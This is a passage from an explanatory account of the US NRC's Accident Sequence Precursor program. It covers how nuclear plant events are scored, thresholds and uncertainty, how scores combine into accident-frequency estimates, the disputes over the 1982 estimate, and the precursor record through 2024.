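The lowest threshold, 10⁻⁶, dates from the analysis of 1987 events, according to Sattison. Earlier reports had no numerical cutoff, and those for 1984 to 1986 listed precursors with scores as low as 10⁻¹⁰. For 1987 the analysts found 63 precursors, but only 33 reached the threshold and appeared in the main body of the report. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 scores 10⁻³, just high enough to count as a significant precursor.

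Initiating events often have to meet a higher threshold than 10⁻⁶. A ΔCDP subtracts the plant's ordinary risk, but a CCDP does not, so a reactor that shuts down with everything working still has a CCDP above zero. In the imaginary plant, losing outside power with both generators running has a CCDP of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, even though nothing at the plant is broken. If 10⁻⁶ were the only threshold, the program would spend much of its time on shutdowns in which the safety equipment worked properly.

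The NRC therefore compares each initiating event with a standard mishap at the same plant. This is a shutdown in which all the safety equipment is in order but the plant permanently loses either its main feedwater or its condenser, which turns steam from the turbine back into water. If the higher CCDP of these two losses exceeds 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold for initiating events.

Because of this rule, the transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 did not count as a precursor. After the reactor shut down, the feedwater control system left its valves in manual mode, and too much water went into the steam generators before the operators could reduce the flow. The reactor cooled and its pressure fell far enough to trigger a signal for emergency injection, but the pressure recovered before any water went in. The CCDP was 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

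The NRC (2024) began a special inspection after a switchyard fire shut down the reactor at South Texas 1 in July 2024. The plant lost its outside power, but all three diesel generators and all four auxiliary feedwater pumps started. The CCDP was 4 × 10⁻⁶, two-thirds of Waterford's. Hunter lists the event as a precursor, so the threshold at South Texas 1 must have been below this CCDP.

The two cases show that the rule sets a higher threshold at plants that cope worse with losing feedwater or the condenser, so an event at such a plant can go uncounted even though it was riskier than one counted at another plant. The rule is still useful for finding events that were unusual for the plant concerned, but it does not identify the year's riskiest events, and the number of precursors does not measure risk.

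The South Texas score did not depend on what had started the fire, because a CCDP takes the initiating event as given. The analyst therefore did not have to wait for the inspectors, who were still reviewing an outside evaluation of the probable causes in March 2026, according to the NRC's *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026).

Many precursors have no numerical score, because the program records only a color when it accepts an inspection rating instead of doing its own analysis. Green means a risk below 10⁻⁶, White from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, Yellow from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and Red 10⁻⁴ or more. Only two of the 2024 precursors, both at South Texas 1, had numerical scores.

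### A relief valve at South Texas

One of those two scores is for a pressurizer relief valve, the kind that stuck open at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The calculation shows how much a result can depend on the analyst's choices. After workers replaced a part in November 2021, operators could not open the valve from the control room, and the plant discovered this only in a test in October 2024. *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (Hunter, 2025) traced the fault to a loose fastener on a wire that powered the valve.

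The valve matters in the rare but serious case where a plant cannot get water to its steam generators. Operators can then still cool the core by pumping water into the reactor and letting it escape through a relief valve. South Texas 1 has two such valves. After reviewing calculations of how the plant would behave, Hunter set the model so that one would be enough.

| Part of the score | ΔCDP |
|---|---|
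| One valve broken, the other available (8,724 hours) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One valve broken, the other out of service (36 hours) | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fires inside the plant | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Four other equipment faults during the same year | 14 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | about 25 × 10⁻⁷, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Testing and maintenance took the second valve out of service for only 36 hours, or 0.4 percent of the year. Those hours account for about 13 percent of the risk in the first two rows, because an hour without either valve was nearly 40 times as dangerous as an hour with one.

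The first two rows come from the NRC's own model and total 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, too low for a precursor. Adding the fire estimate raises the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just over the threshold, and the four other faults bring it to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which the NRC rounds to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The last of these additions is debatable. The program had already analyzed the four faults, most of them in the plant's chilled-water system, and found each one too minor to be a precursor. According to Hunter's figures, they would have added up to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ even if the valve had worked, and the broken valve raised that total only slightly, to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. More than half of the score therefore comes from risk that the valve did not cause. The score is a fair measure of the plant's combined faults that year, but it is too high as a measure of the valve fault, which itself added little more than 10⁻⁶.

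The July power loss also happened while the valve was broken, though nobody at the plant knew about the valve at the time. Hunter did not add the power loss's score to the total, because a CCDP and a ΔCDP are different measures and adding them would have counted some of the risk twice. The analysis of the power loss already included the broken valve, which raised the CCDP from 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

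### Where scores are uncertain

SAPHIRE can estimate how uncertainty in the failure probabilities affects a result. For the 8,724 hours in which only one relief valve was out of service, the 5th and 95th percentiles were 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, a roughly 40-fold range that includes the precursor threshold. This range does not include errors in the model's structure, such as a missing hazard or a wrong assumption about what the crew would do. Travers describes how analysts test such assumptions by changing them and recalculating.

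**Human reliability.** Equipment failure rates come from tests and use in many plants, but few crews have had to restore power with an hour left before core damage, so analysts estimate their chance of failure largely by judgment. In the imaginary plant, if the crew were twice as likely as assumed to miss either deadline, the score for the event in which generator A failed would double, from 2.7 × 10⁻³ to 5.5 × 10⁻³. The tree also has no branch for a crew that makes things worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut the injection flow.

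Common-cause failures, which disable several machines at once, are rare, so analysts have little data on how often they happen. If 1 generator failure in 10 had a shared cause, rather than 1 in 20, the same event would score 4.6 × 10⁻³. If no failures had a shared cause, it would score 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ and would no longer be a significant precursor.

**Exposure time.** A ΔCDP is proportional to how long the fault lasted, and often nobody knows when it began. If a generator passes its test one month and fails the next, it may have broken at any time between the two. The relief valve's fault had a clear starting date and lasted three years, but Hunter counted only one. The NRC's handbook for these analyses, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2017), sets that maximum. Without it, the part of the score from the valve alone would have been about three times as high.

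For most of the program's history, analysts considered fires, floods and earthquakes only when one of them shut down a reactor or when the broken equipment was meant to protect against one, such as a fire barrier. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its SPAR risk models in December 2017, and analysts have included high winds since 2020. Most of the models still don't cover fires and floods that start inside the plant.

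High winds accounted for 59 percent of the risk that Hunter calculated for the relief valve fault with the NRC's model. Most of that came from a scenario in which a hurricane with winds of 130 to 156 miles per hour cuts off outside power. Earthquakes added almost no risk. Before 2020, the same fault would have scored less than half as much.

Hunter had to use the operator's model to estimate the risk from fires. In that model, the frequency of core damage from fires was 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and it would be 1.78 times as high if the relief valve were certain to fail. The increase is 0.78 × 6.3 × 10⁻⁷, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ over a year. This is an approximation, because it assumes that the valve could not open at all, when only the manual control had failed, and it does not cover the 36 hours in which both valves were out. Hunter did no calculation for floods, because they contributed very little to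 the plant's risk in the operator's model.

### When the operator sees it differently

A regulator and an operator can thus agree on every fact about an event and still calculate different scores. With the NRC's model alone, the valve fault fell below the threshold for a precursor. Hunter filled a gap in that model by adding the figure for fires from the operator's model, which put the fault just over the threshold.

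According to Sattison, plant operators have reviewed analyses before publication, starting with those of events in 1992. From 2006 the NRC sent them only analyses with scores of 10⁻⁴ or more, but since 2024 it has sent them the analysis of every precursor and given them 30 days to respond. They can repeat the calculation with the SPAR model of their own plant. They do not have to reply, but if they propose a change to the analysis, they will probably need documents to support it. In 2002, according to Travers, the final report on each event recorded the reviewers' comments and any technical disagreements.

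Operators have a stronger reason to contest an inspection finding, because it blames them for a "performance deficiency". After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC issued a preliminary finding with a risk rating above Green. After reviewing the operator's evaluation, the agency decided there had been no performance deficiency. It recorded a minor violation over maintenance instructions but could not directly attribute the generator's failure to it.

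The operator had succeeded on the question of fault, but this did not settle how dangerous the failure had been. The precursor program had no final inspection rating to adopt, so it did its own analysis, which does not consider fault. According to Hunter, the ΔCDP was 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Sequoyah's first reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its second, so the failure counted as a precursor at both.

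## Adding the scores up into an accident frequency

Once analysts have scored the precursors from a period, they can combine the scores into an estimate of how often accidents should happen. The basic method is to add up the conditional accident probabilities and divide by the exposure:

Accident frequency = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Each p is the score of one precursor, and T is the exposure in reactor-years. If 1,000 reactor-years produce 100 precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the scores add up to 0.1. The estimate is then 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

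### Why precursors give a steadier estimate than accidents

Suppose precursors occur independently at an average rate of ν per reactor-year, and each has the same probability p of becoming an accident. The true accident frequency is then νp.

An analyst who counts accidents over T reactor-years will see νpT of them on average. The variance of such a count equals its average, so it is also νpT. The estimated frequency is the count divided by T, so its variance is νpT/T², or νp/T.

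The number of precursors observed has a mean and variance of νT. Multiplying this count by p/T gives an estimate of the accident frequency with a variance of νp²/T, which is p times the variance of the estimate from counting accidents. If 1 precursor in 1,000 becomes an accident, counting precursors instead of accidents cuts the variance by a factor of 1,000.

In the example with 100 precursors, the standard deviation of the count is √100, or 10, so chance typically moves the estimate by about 10%. Over the same 1,000 reactor-years, the fleet would have only 0.1 accidents on average, so an analyst counting accidents would see none about 90% of the time and estimate a frequency of zero. After a single accident, the estimate would be 1 per 1,000 reactor-years, ten times too high. Reducing the error to 10% this way would take about 100 accidents, or a million reactor-years.

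The gain is smaller when the scores are unequal. The variance of the total is roughly the sum of the squared scores, so one large score adds more variance than many small scores with the same sum. Adding one event with a score of 0.1 to the 100 precursors doubles the total to 0.2 and raises the typical error from 10% to 50%, because half of the total now depends on whether that one event happened.

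### When the scores are wrong

All of this assumes that the analyst knows p. If the true probability is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, even though the calculated random error is still 10%. Having 10,000 precursors would reduce the random error to 1% but leave the estimate ten times too low. Mistakes that differ from one event to the next partly cancel out, but a mistake in a figure that every analysis uses, such as the failure rate of a common type of pump, pushes all the scores in the same direction.

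The accident record is unlikely to reveal the problem. If p is 1 in 1,000, 100 precursors will produce no accident about 90% of the time. If p is 1 in 100, they will produce none about 37% of the time. An accident-free record fits both values, so analysts have to defend p on engineering grounds.

### Counting the same risk twice

Even if every score is right, their sum can be too high. Suppose an accident happens only if barriers A and B both fail, and 1,000 disturbances call on both. A fails 1 time in 50 and B fails 1 time in 20, independently, so the expected number of accidents is one. A will fail about 20 times, and each failure scores 1 in 20, the chance that B fails too, so these scores add up to about 1, which is correct. B will fail about 50 times, and each failure scores 1 in 50, so these scores also add up to about 1. An analyst who adds both groups gets 2, because each group already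 accounts for the whole risk of a joint failure.

The same thing happens along an event tree. In the first event-tree example, the plants each have one diesel generator and one steam-driven pump, and they lose outside power 100 times in 1,000 reactor-years. Those 100 losses should lead to an average of 0.1 core-damage accidents in total, but scoring every loss of power gives a different total.

| What happened | Expected number | Score of each event | Sum of scores |
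|---|---|---|---|
| The generator started | 98 | 0.001 | 0.098 |
| The generator failed and the pump worked | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Both failed and the core was damaged | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All losses of power | 100 | | 0.293 |

The sum is almost three times the true figure because events are scored as if a barrier that worked could have failed. Each of the 98 events in which the generator started receives a score for the chance of it failing to start, even though the fleet's record also contains the events in which it did fail. A tree with more barriers in a row would inflate the sum further.

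An analyst can avoid this by choosing one point on the tree in advance and counting only there. Scoring all 100 losses of power at 0.001 gives a total of 0.1, as does scoring the two generator failures at 0.05. Counting losses of power has a smaller random error, 10% compared with about 70% for generator failures, but it depends on the failure rates of both the generator and the pump rather than the pump's alone.

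Cooke and Goossens (1990) also found that the American program's way of adding scores tended to overestimate the accident frequency. Their paper, *The Accident Sequence Precursor Methodology for the European Post-Seveso Era*, considered the method for use in other hazardous industries in Europe.

### Risk that the sum leaves out

Other features of the method lower the total. Analysts drop events that score below the threshold, even though many small scores can add up. Twenty initiating events like the Waterford transformer fire, at 6 × 10⁻⁶ each, would contribute 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, above the threshold for an important precursor. But dropping routine initiating events also removes some double counting, so a lower threshold would not necessarily give a better estimate.

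The sum also omits events that nobody reported or recognized. It omits most of the plants' ordinary risk as well, because a ΔCDP includes only the increase caused by a fault. A fleet with no precursors in a given year would have a sum of zero, even though its reactors would still have had some risk.

Analysts can't assume that the upward and downward errors cancel, since they have different causes and nobody has measured most of them. The program's first report had all of these problems.

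### The 1982 estimate

That report was *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982). Minarick and Kukielka, who worked for the contractor Science Applications, did the study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory on behalf of the NRC. They chose 529 of about 19,400 event reports for detailed review and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which had scores of about 10⁻³ or more. They estimated that severe core damage occurred in American reactors 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979.

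WASH-1400 had put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, so the new figure was 34 to 90 times higher. Part of the gap came from the definitions, because a core can be severely damaged without melting. Duke Power, a plant operator, estimated that severe damage was about ten times as likely as a melt. Adjusting for that would still leave the new estimate three to nine times higher than the one in WASH-1400. The NRC's commissioners met for a briefing on the report.

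The upper figure is the sum of the 52 scores, about 1.94, divided by 432 reactor-years, which gives 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Three events account for most of the total. The accident at Three Mile Island scored 1 because it had actually happened. A 1975 fire in the electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama scored 0.39. In 1978, the Rancho Seco plant in California lost power to many of its instruments in an incident that started with a light bulb, and its steam generators dried out. That event scored 0.25. The other 49 precursors contributed about 0.3 in total.

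Because of these three events, the estimate was much less precise than precursors can make it. Applying the sum-of-squares rule to the 52 scores gives a random error of about 57%, compared with 100% for an estimate based on the one accident alone. In the preface, William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center responsible for the work, noted that Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. He asked whether anyone could say if such an accident should be expected once every 4 years or once every 100. A simple calculation from that one accident suggested to him that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

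The lower figure allowed for overcounting. *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983) records Minarick's explanation to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that advises the NRC. He said the total might be three times too high because the original calculation had treated all the failures on the event trees as independent. But one accident in 432 reactor-years is 2.3 per 1,000, so a total that counts Three Mile Island in full cannot be as low as 1.7. The correction seems to have scaled down the contribution from that accident along with the probabilities assigned to the near misses.

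A member of the NRC's licensing staff told the same meeting that giving Three Mile Island a score of 1 biased the estimate. He proposed dividing every event, including the accident, into an observed part and a hypothetical remainder. Minogue noted that analysts have to fix the division before anyone looks at the data, because otherwise they could choose it to suit the result.

Some events were also missing from the sum. When the team reread a tenth of the reports, they found four precursors they had overlooked, and estimated that they had caught 83% of all precursors. Leaving out the 117 precursors below the cutoff of 10⁻³ mattered less, because they would have raised the total by only 6% even if each had scored 10⁻³.

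The score for Davis-Besse was a larger problem. The NRC staff member pointed out that the study had given a low probability to the event that most resembled Three Mile Island. Minarick replied that the operator's report had contained too little about the crew's interference with the emergency injection. That interference had alarmed the manufacturer's engineer. A score of even 0.1 would have made the event the fourth most serious on the list.

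### The industry's recalculation

In September 1982 the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) published a review that put the severe core damage frequency 30 times lower than the study had. INPO's reviewers objected that the study's simplified event trees left out equipment that could have prevented an accident. They also thought the study counted some faults that had not disabled a system and gave operators too little credit for improvising.

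According to Minogue's office, INPO had apparently arrived at the factor of 30 by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the totals of the remaining scores. But many of those scores were for faults found during tests, when no initiating event had occurred, and the office argued that a core damage frequency should not include them. When the office compared the two sets of figures on the same basis, they differed by a factor of about six.

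| Event | Precursor study, per 1,000 reactor-years | INPO, per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.90 | 0.008 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.58 | 0.0008 |
| All other events | about 0.7 | 0.12 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0.76 |

For Three Mile Island, the difference comes from the number of reactor-years. INPO spread the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years instead of 432, by including foreign reactors and operation up to 1982. Minogue objected that INPO had not looked for precursors in the added years. His objection is sound, because adding years without counting their precursors lowers the estimated rate.

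The Browns Ferry scores differ a hundredfold, even though both groups used much the same event tree. Core damage required the high-pressure water supply to fail, and also a failure either to lower the reactor's pressure or to supply water at low pressure afterwards. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) sets out the probabilities each group assigned.

| Failure | Precursor study | INPO |
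|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |

INPO's figures give 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.01), or about 0.0035. The study's figures give about 0.33, and an allowance for a later loss of long-term cooling raises the score to 0.39.

Basin and colleagues worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, but they criticized the study's treatment of this event. The fire had knocked out three high-pressure systems, but a small pump that normally served the control rods kept running. It delivered about 100 gallons a minute, and about 218 would have been enough to keep the core covered from 40 minutes after shutdown. The crew could have raised the flow to about 225 by opening one valve on a test line, so a probability of 1.0 was too high. INPO's 0.05 is harder to judge because the crew cooled the reactor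 another way and never tried the valve. Nobody knows how likely they were to think of it if they had needed it.

Auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators, was another point of dispute. The study based its failure rate on eight events. It counted a failure as 1 if the crew could not have repaired it quickly, 0.5 if they could have repaired it on the spot, and 0.1 if they could have fixed it from the control room. The weighted total was 6.1 failures, or 1.1 per 1,000 demands. INPO's figure was a fifth of that, and WASH-1400's was a thirtieth. Basin and colleagues noted that more than half of the events happened at plants that the NRC had ranked as having fairly reliable auxiliary feedwater. This suggests that the rankings were too favorable, although eight events are too few to be sure.

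Operators also found plainer errors. Dairyland Power complained that the study had misunderstood the cooling systems at its La Crosse plant in Wisconsin, and Oak Ridge agreed that one event should have scored 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.8 × 10⁻². This 150-fold correction lowered the national total by only about 1%, because the three largest events dominated the sum.

### What the two sides were estimating

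INPO also gave plants credit for improvements made after Three Mile Island. Minogue's office answered that the study estimated the risk that had existed from 1969 to 1979, and that INPO kept treating it as a forecast. A repair made in 1980 could not have prevented an accident in 1975. Both positions were reasonable, but they concerned different periods, so more work on the event trees would not have made the results agree.

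After considering the reviews, the contractors lowered their range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The risk studies published for individual plants by then averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. Minogue thought this was "not inconsistent" with the precursor results if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco and allowed for the uncertainty in both. He assumed that the repairs prompted by those three events had worked.

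Leaving them out makes sense for estimating future risk, but it weakens the comparison as a test of the plant studies. Those studies had trouble accounting for crews that make an accident worse and fires that disable several systems, and both had happened. Minogue's office also multiplied the study's own failure rates along ordinary event trees, ignoring which failures had actually coincided, and got 0.67 per 1,000 reactor-years for pressurized-water reactors. Much of the gap between that figure and 4.5 comes from failures that occurred together in real events.

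In May 1983 the full Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sided with neither the study nor INPO in its *ACRS Report on the Accident Sequence Precursor Study* (1983). The NRC's staff had told the committee that their checks supported the study on some events and INPO on others. The committee expected large differences to remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees, because so much depended on opinion, especially about human error. Neither group had analyzed its uncertainty. The committee wanted the program to keep estimating average risk, but thought its numerical results needed much more work before anyone could consider them meaningful.

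Basin and colleagues similarly thought the scores were good enough to rank events, but that the overall frequency was only an "indicator" of the industry's past performance. Another NRC office had warned about how to interpret the average. If 99 plants each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 and one plant has a frequency of 1 in 100, the average is about 2 in 10,000. That one plant contributes half of the average, which is about double the frequency at each of the others.

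### Bayesian estimates

Kaplan (1990), in *On the Inclusion of Precursor and Near Miss Events in Quantitative Risk Assessments*, used the space shuttle as an example to show how Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can replace adding scores. The method uses each precursor to revise the frequencies and failure probabilities on the event tree, then recalculates the accident frequency from the revised tree.

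To illustrate the effect, suppose the evidence so far for the imaginary plant with one generator is one loss of power in 10 years, one generator failure in 50 starts and one pump failure in 20 starts. The table gives the revised estimates after one more year, depending on what happens that year.

| What happens in the year | Loss of power, per year | Generator fails | Pump fails | Core damage frequency, per year |
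|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate beforehand | 1/10 | 1/50 | 1/20 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power is not lost | 1/11 | 1/50 | 1/20 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power is lost, generator starts | 2/11 | 1/51 | 1/20 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power is lost, generator fails, pump works | 2/11 | 2/51 | 1/21 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power is lost and both fail | 2/11 | 2/51 | 2/21 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each observation enters the calculation once, so the double counting disappears. A barrier that works can also lower an estimate, whereas in a simple sum it never reduces the total. If power is lost and the generator fails but the pump works, the estimates for power loss and generator failure go up, and the estimate for pump failure goes down slightly.

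The method still relies on the tree. In the last row the plant has had a core damage accident, yet the estimate rises only to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which would make the accident extraordinarily bad luck. Most engineers would instead suspect that the tree was wrong, for instance because the two machines shared a cause of failure.

Dependence is hard to estimate because the relevant evidence is scarce. Plants test their pumps often, but usually while the generator is working, and the accident frequency depends on how often a pump fails when the generator has failed. In 1,000 reactor-years, the imaginary fleet needs a pump in those conditions only about twice. Even if the pump worked both times, it might still fail half the time, since two successes in a row would then happen 1 time in 4.

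*The Performance of Precursor-Based Estimators for Rare Event Frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) examined how well different estimators perform. *An Application of Copulas to Accident Precursor Analysis* (1998), by the same researchers, dealt with dependence directly. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions and specifies how strongly they are related. It lets an analyst state how far a pump's record in normal conditions should count as evidence about its behavior in an emergency. Hundreds of tests are informative if the pump's performance in the two conditions is closely related, but otherwise they add little to the evidence from the two emergencies. The analyst still has to choose the strength of the relationship, but the copula makes that choice explicit.

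In *The US NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) developed a Bayesian estimate of core damage frequency for the American program. Such an estimate depends heavily on its starting point when there have been few accidents. Suppose an analyst working with the 1982 figures starts from the plant studies' average of 0.3 per 1,000 reactor-years and gives it the weight of half an accident in 1,667 reactor-years. Adding the precursor study's total of 1.94 in 432 reactor-years, as if it were a count of accidents, gives about 1.2 per 1,000. If the analyst gives the plant studies ten times as much weight, the result is 0.4 per 1,000. Any overcounting in the 1.94 also carries through to the result, because Bayes' theorem doesn't correct it.

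### The ASP index

The NRC still adds up scores, but for a more limited purpose. To calculate the ASP index, the program adds the CCDPs and ΔCDPs of a year's precursors and divides the total by the number of reactor-years. The index measures the average risk per plant from that year's precursors. In October 1994 the NRC's staff committed to reporting on the program every year and began to include quantitative results for each year.

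The index has the same form as the 1982 estimate, and most of the same objections apply. It leaves out events below the threshold, may count some risks more than once, and mixes two measures that are not strictly comparable. A precursor that has only a color rating also has no single value to add, because a "White" finding covers a tenfold range.

The index can still show whether precursors have become more or less serious if analysts calculate it the same way each year. But one event can outweigh all the others. In a fleet of 100 reactors, ten precursors of 5 × 10⁻⁶ each give an index of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. One additional precursor of 10⁻³ would multiply the index by 21, even if nothing had changed at the other 99 plants.

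The index is also not a forecast, because plants fix the faults that precursors reveal. If a company repairs a defective valve, next year's risk is lower than this year's score implies. A new kind of fault adds nothing to the index until it has caused an event. The largest events also affect comparisons between periods. According to Minogue, Oak Ridge's preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years, one-eighteenth of the upper figure for 1969 to 1979. Without Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, the earlier figure would have been about 0.7, and the fall would have been less than threefold.

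## What the US nuclear record shows and how the regulator has used it

The NRC's 2024 description of the program lists every significant precursor (a score of 10⁻³ or more) since 1969. The list has 57 events and leaves out Three Mile Island, where core damage occurred. Of the 57, 41 happened before 1980, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s, one in 2002 and none from 2003 to 2024.

### The highest-scoring events

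The table gives the eight highest scores, followed by two later events at Davis-Besse. That plant appears on the list seven times, more than any other.

| Date | Plant | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | A cable fire disabled all emergency core cooling | 4 × 10⁻¹ |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco, California | Instruments lost power and a steam generator dried out | 3 × 10⁻¹ |
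| April 1974 | Point Beach 1, Wisconsin | Clogged strainers restricted the backup feedwater pumps | 3 × 10⁻² |
| May 1974 | Turkey Point 3, Florida | All three backup feedwater pumps failed to start in a test | 3 × 10⁻² |
| November 1975 | Kewaunee, Wisconsin | Clogged strainers restricted the backup feedwater pumps | 3 × 10⁻² |
| December 1977 | Davis-Besse, Ohio | Both backup feedwater pumps proved inoperable in a test | 3 × 10⁻² |
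| May 1979 | Oyster Creek, New Jersey | The reactor lost its feedwater, then a backup cooling system failed | 3 × 10⁻² |
| March 1971 | La Crosse, Wisconsin | A switchyard fire cut off outside power for 61 minutes | 2 × 10⁻² |
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | The plant lost its feedwater and operators shut off the backup by mistake | 1 × 10⁻² |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid, combined with other faults | 6 × 10⁻³ |

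The Browns Ferry fire began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks in a wall seal. The operators lost the first reactor's emergency cooling and could no longer monitor its power. Workers kept the core cool by fetching reels of cable from a warehouse and improvising power connections to ordinary pumps. Lochbaum explains that the score is still so high because no rule required the warehouse to stock those reels, the plant tested the pumps less thoroughly than its safety equipment, and a single mistake could have used up the time available.

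At Rancho Seco, faulty instruments showed enough water in the steam generator while it was drying out, so the operators were slow to open the backup supply. The Crystal River plant in Florida had a similar instrument failure in February 1980, and a pressurizer relief valve also stuck open. About 70 percent of the affected instruments were not working or were inaccurate. The operators left the emergency injection running because they decided they knew too little to justify stopping it. About 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment building, but the event scored 5 × 10⁻³, one-sixtieth of the score for Rancho Seco.

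Four of the events that scored 3 × 10⁻² involved the backup feedwater pumps, and three of those clearly show common-cause failure. At Kewaunee, resin beads had leaked into the tank that supplied the pumps and clogged the strainers of all three. At Point Beach, debris had partly or almost completely blocked every pump's strainer. At Turkey Point, workers had overtightened the packing on two pumps, though the third failed for a separate reason.

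The corrosion at Davis-Besse was discovered in February 2002. Reactor coolant, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracked nozzles in the vessel's lid and eaten into the steel. The score, a ΔCDP, also covers other faults analysts found there. Debris could have clogged the sump that supplies the emergency pumps, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have failed while recirculating the water. The faults were more dangerous in combination, because a hole in the lid would have released coolant and the plant would then have needed the sump and the pumps.

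### Scores and counts that changed

The scores for the two worst events differ from those in the 1982 study only by rounding. Browns Ferry went from 0.39 to 0.4 and Rancho Seco from 0.25 to 0.3. The list also gives the 1971 switchyard fire a score of 2 × 10⁻², which is close to the La Crosse score that Oak Ridge had agreed to lower 150-fold. If it is the same event, the NRC never applied the correction, and the fire should not be on the list.

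The number of events also varies by source. The 1982 study scored 52 events at about 10⁻³ or more, including Three Mile Island, but the current list has only 41 from the same years besides Three Mile Island. Lochbaum counts 26 events above 10⁻³ from 1969 to 2005 but doesn't list them. Neither he nor the NRC explains these differences.

The older, cruder models may have overestimated some events, but not by enough to account for the long decline. The 41 early events happened in about 432 reactor-years, a rate of 95 per 1,000. From 2003 to 2024, roughly 100 reactors ran for about 2,200 reactor-years without a significant precursor, so by the 3/N rule the rate was probably below 1.4 per 1,000. Even if every early score were ten times too high, 13 events would still reach 10⁻³. That would be 30 per 1,000 reactor-years, more than 20 times the later upper limit.

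For less serious precursors, the older counts are probably too low. The NRC explains that its screening in the 1970s and 1980s usually dropped failures that left a redundant train working, and analysts later found that such failures can exceed 10⁻⁶. Even so, precursors of all sizes have become significantly less frequent since 1969. The agency thinks safety has improved, but advises against judging the trend from precursor data alone.

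### The decade from 2015 to 2024

The program identified 74 precursors in these ten years, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began, according to Hunter. Two of them, both losses of outside power with scores of at least 10⁻⁴, account for about 65 percent of the decade's total risk from precursors.

These figures imply that the decade's scores add up to at most about 3 × 10⁻³, since neither event was a significant precursor and each therefore scored less than 10⁻³. Over some 950 reactor-years, that is at most about 0.003 per 1,000 reactor-years. The figure for 1969 to 1979 was about 0.7, more than 200 times higher, even without that period's three largest events. Changes in the models make the exact ratio unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

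Within the decade, Hunter found no significant trend in the rate of precursors or in the ASP index. He tested nine overlapping groups of precursors, and only those at boiling-water reactors showed a trend, a barely significant decline. Nine independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 37 percent of the time.

Hunter takes the lack of an upward trend as a sign that plant operators are managing risk effectively and that the NRC's oversight works. The lack of a trend is weak evidence for this, because the yearly numbers are small and erratic. NRC (2019) reported six precursors for 2018, two of which had happened in late 2017, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2019 Annual Report* (2020) counted two. There were ten in 2024. With only 74 precursors in the decade, the second half would have needed about 60 percent more than the first for a simple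 comparison to show a significant difference.

Diesel generator failures are the most worrying part of the record. From 2022 to 2024 the program counted 16 precursors involving them, matching the three-year high set in 1990 to 1992. The fleet has shrunk since then, so the rate per reactor is now higher. But the failures at Sequoyah and Susquehanna each counted twice, so the 16 precursors represent at most 14 failures. The increase is not statistically significant over the full decade, but it deserves attention because the two precursors that dominated the decade's risk were losses of outside power, when a plant needs its diesel generators.

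Hunter also found that, when inspectors had found fault with the operator, the most common causes of equipment failure were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programs, the systems plants use to record and fix their own problems.

### What the NRC does with the scores

The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the agency must report to Congress every year on "abnormal occurrences", which the law defines as unscheduled events that the agency considers significant for public health or safety. Significant precursors go into this report and into a second one on the agency's performance. The NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence. Because the program has found no significant precursors since 2002, members of Congress who read only these reports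 would learn little about the smaller problems it identifies, such as the diesel failures.

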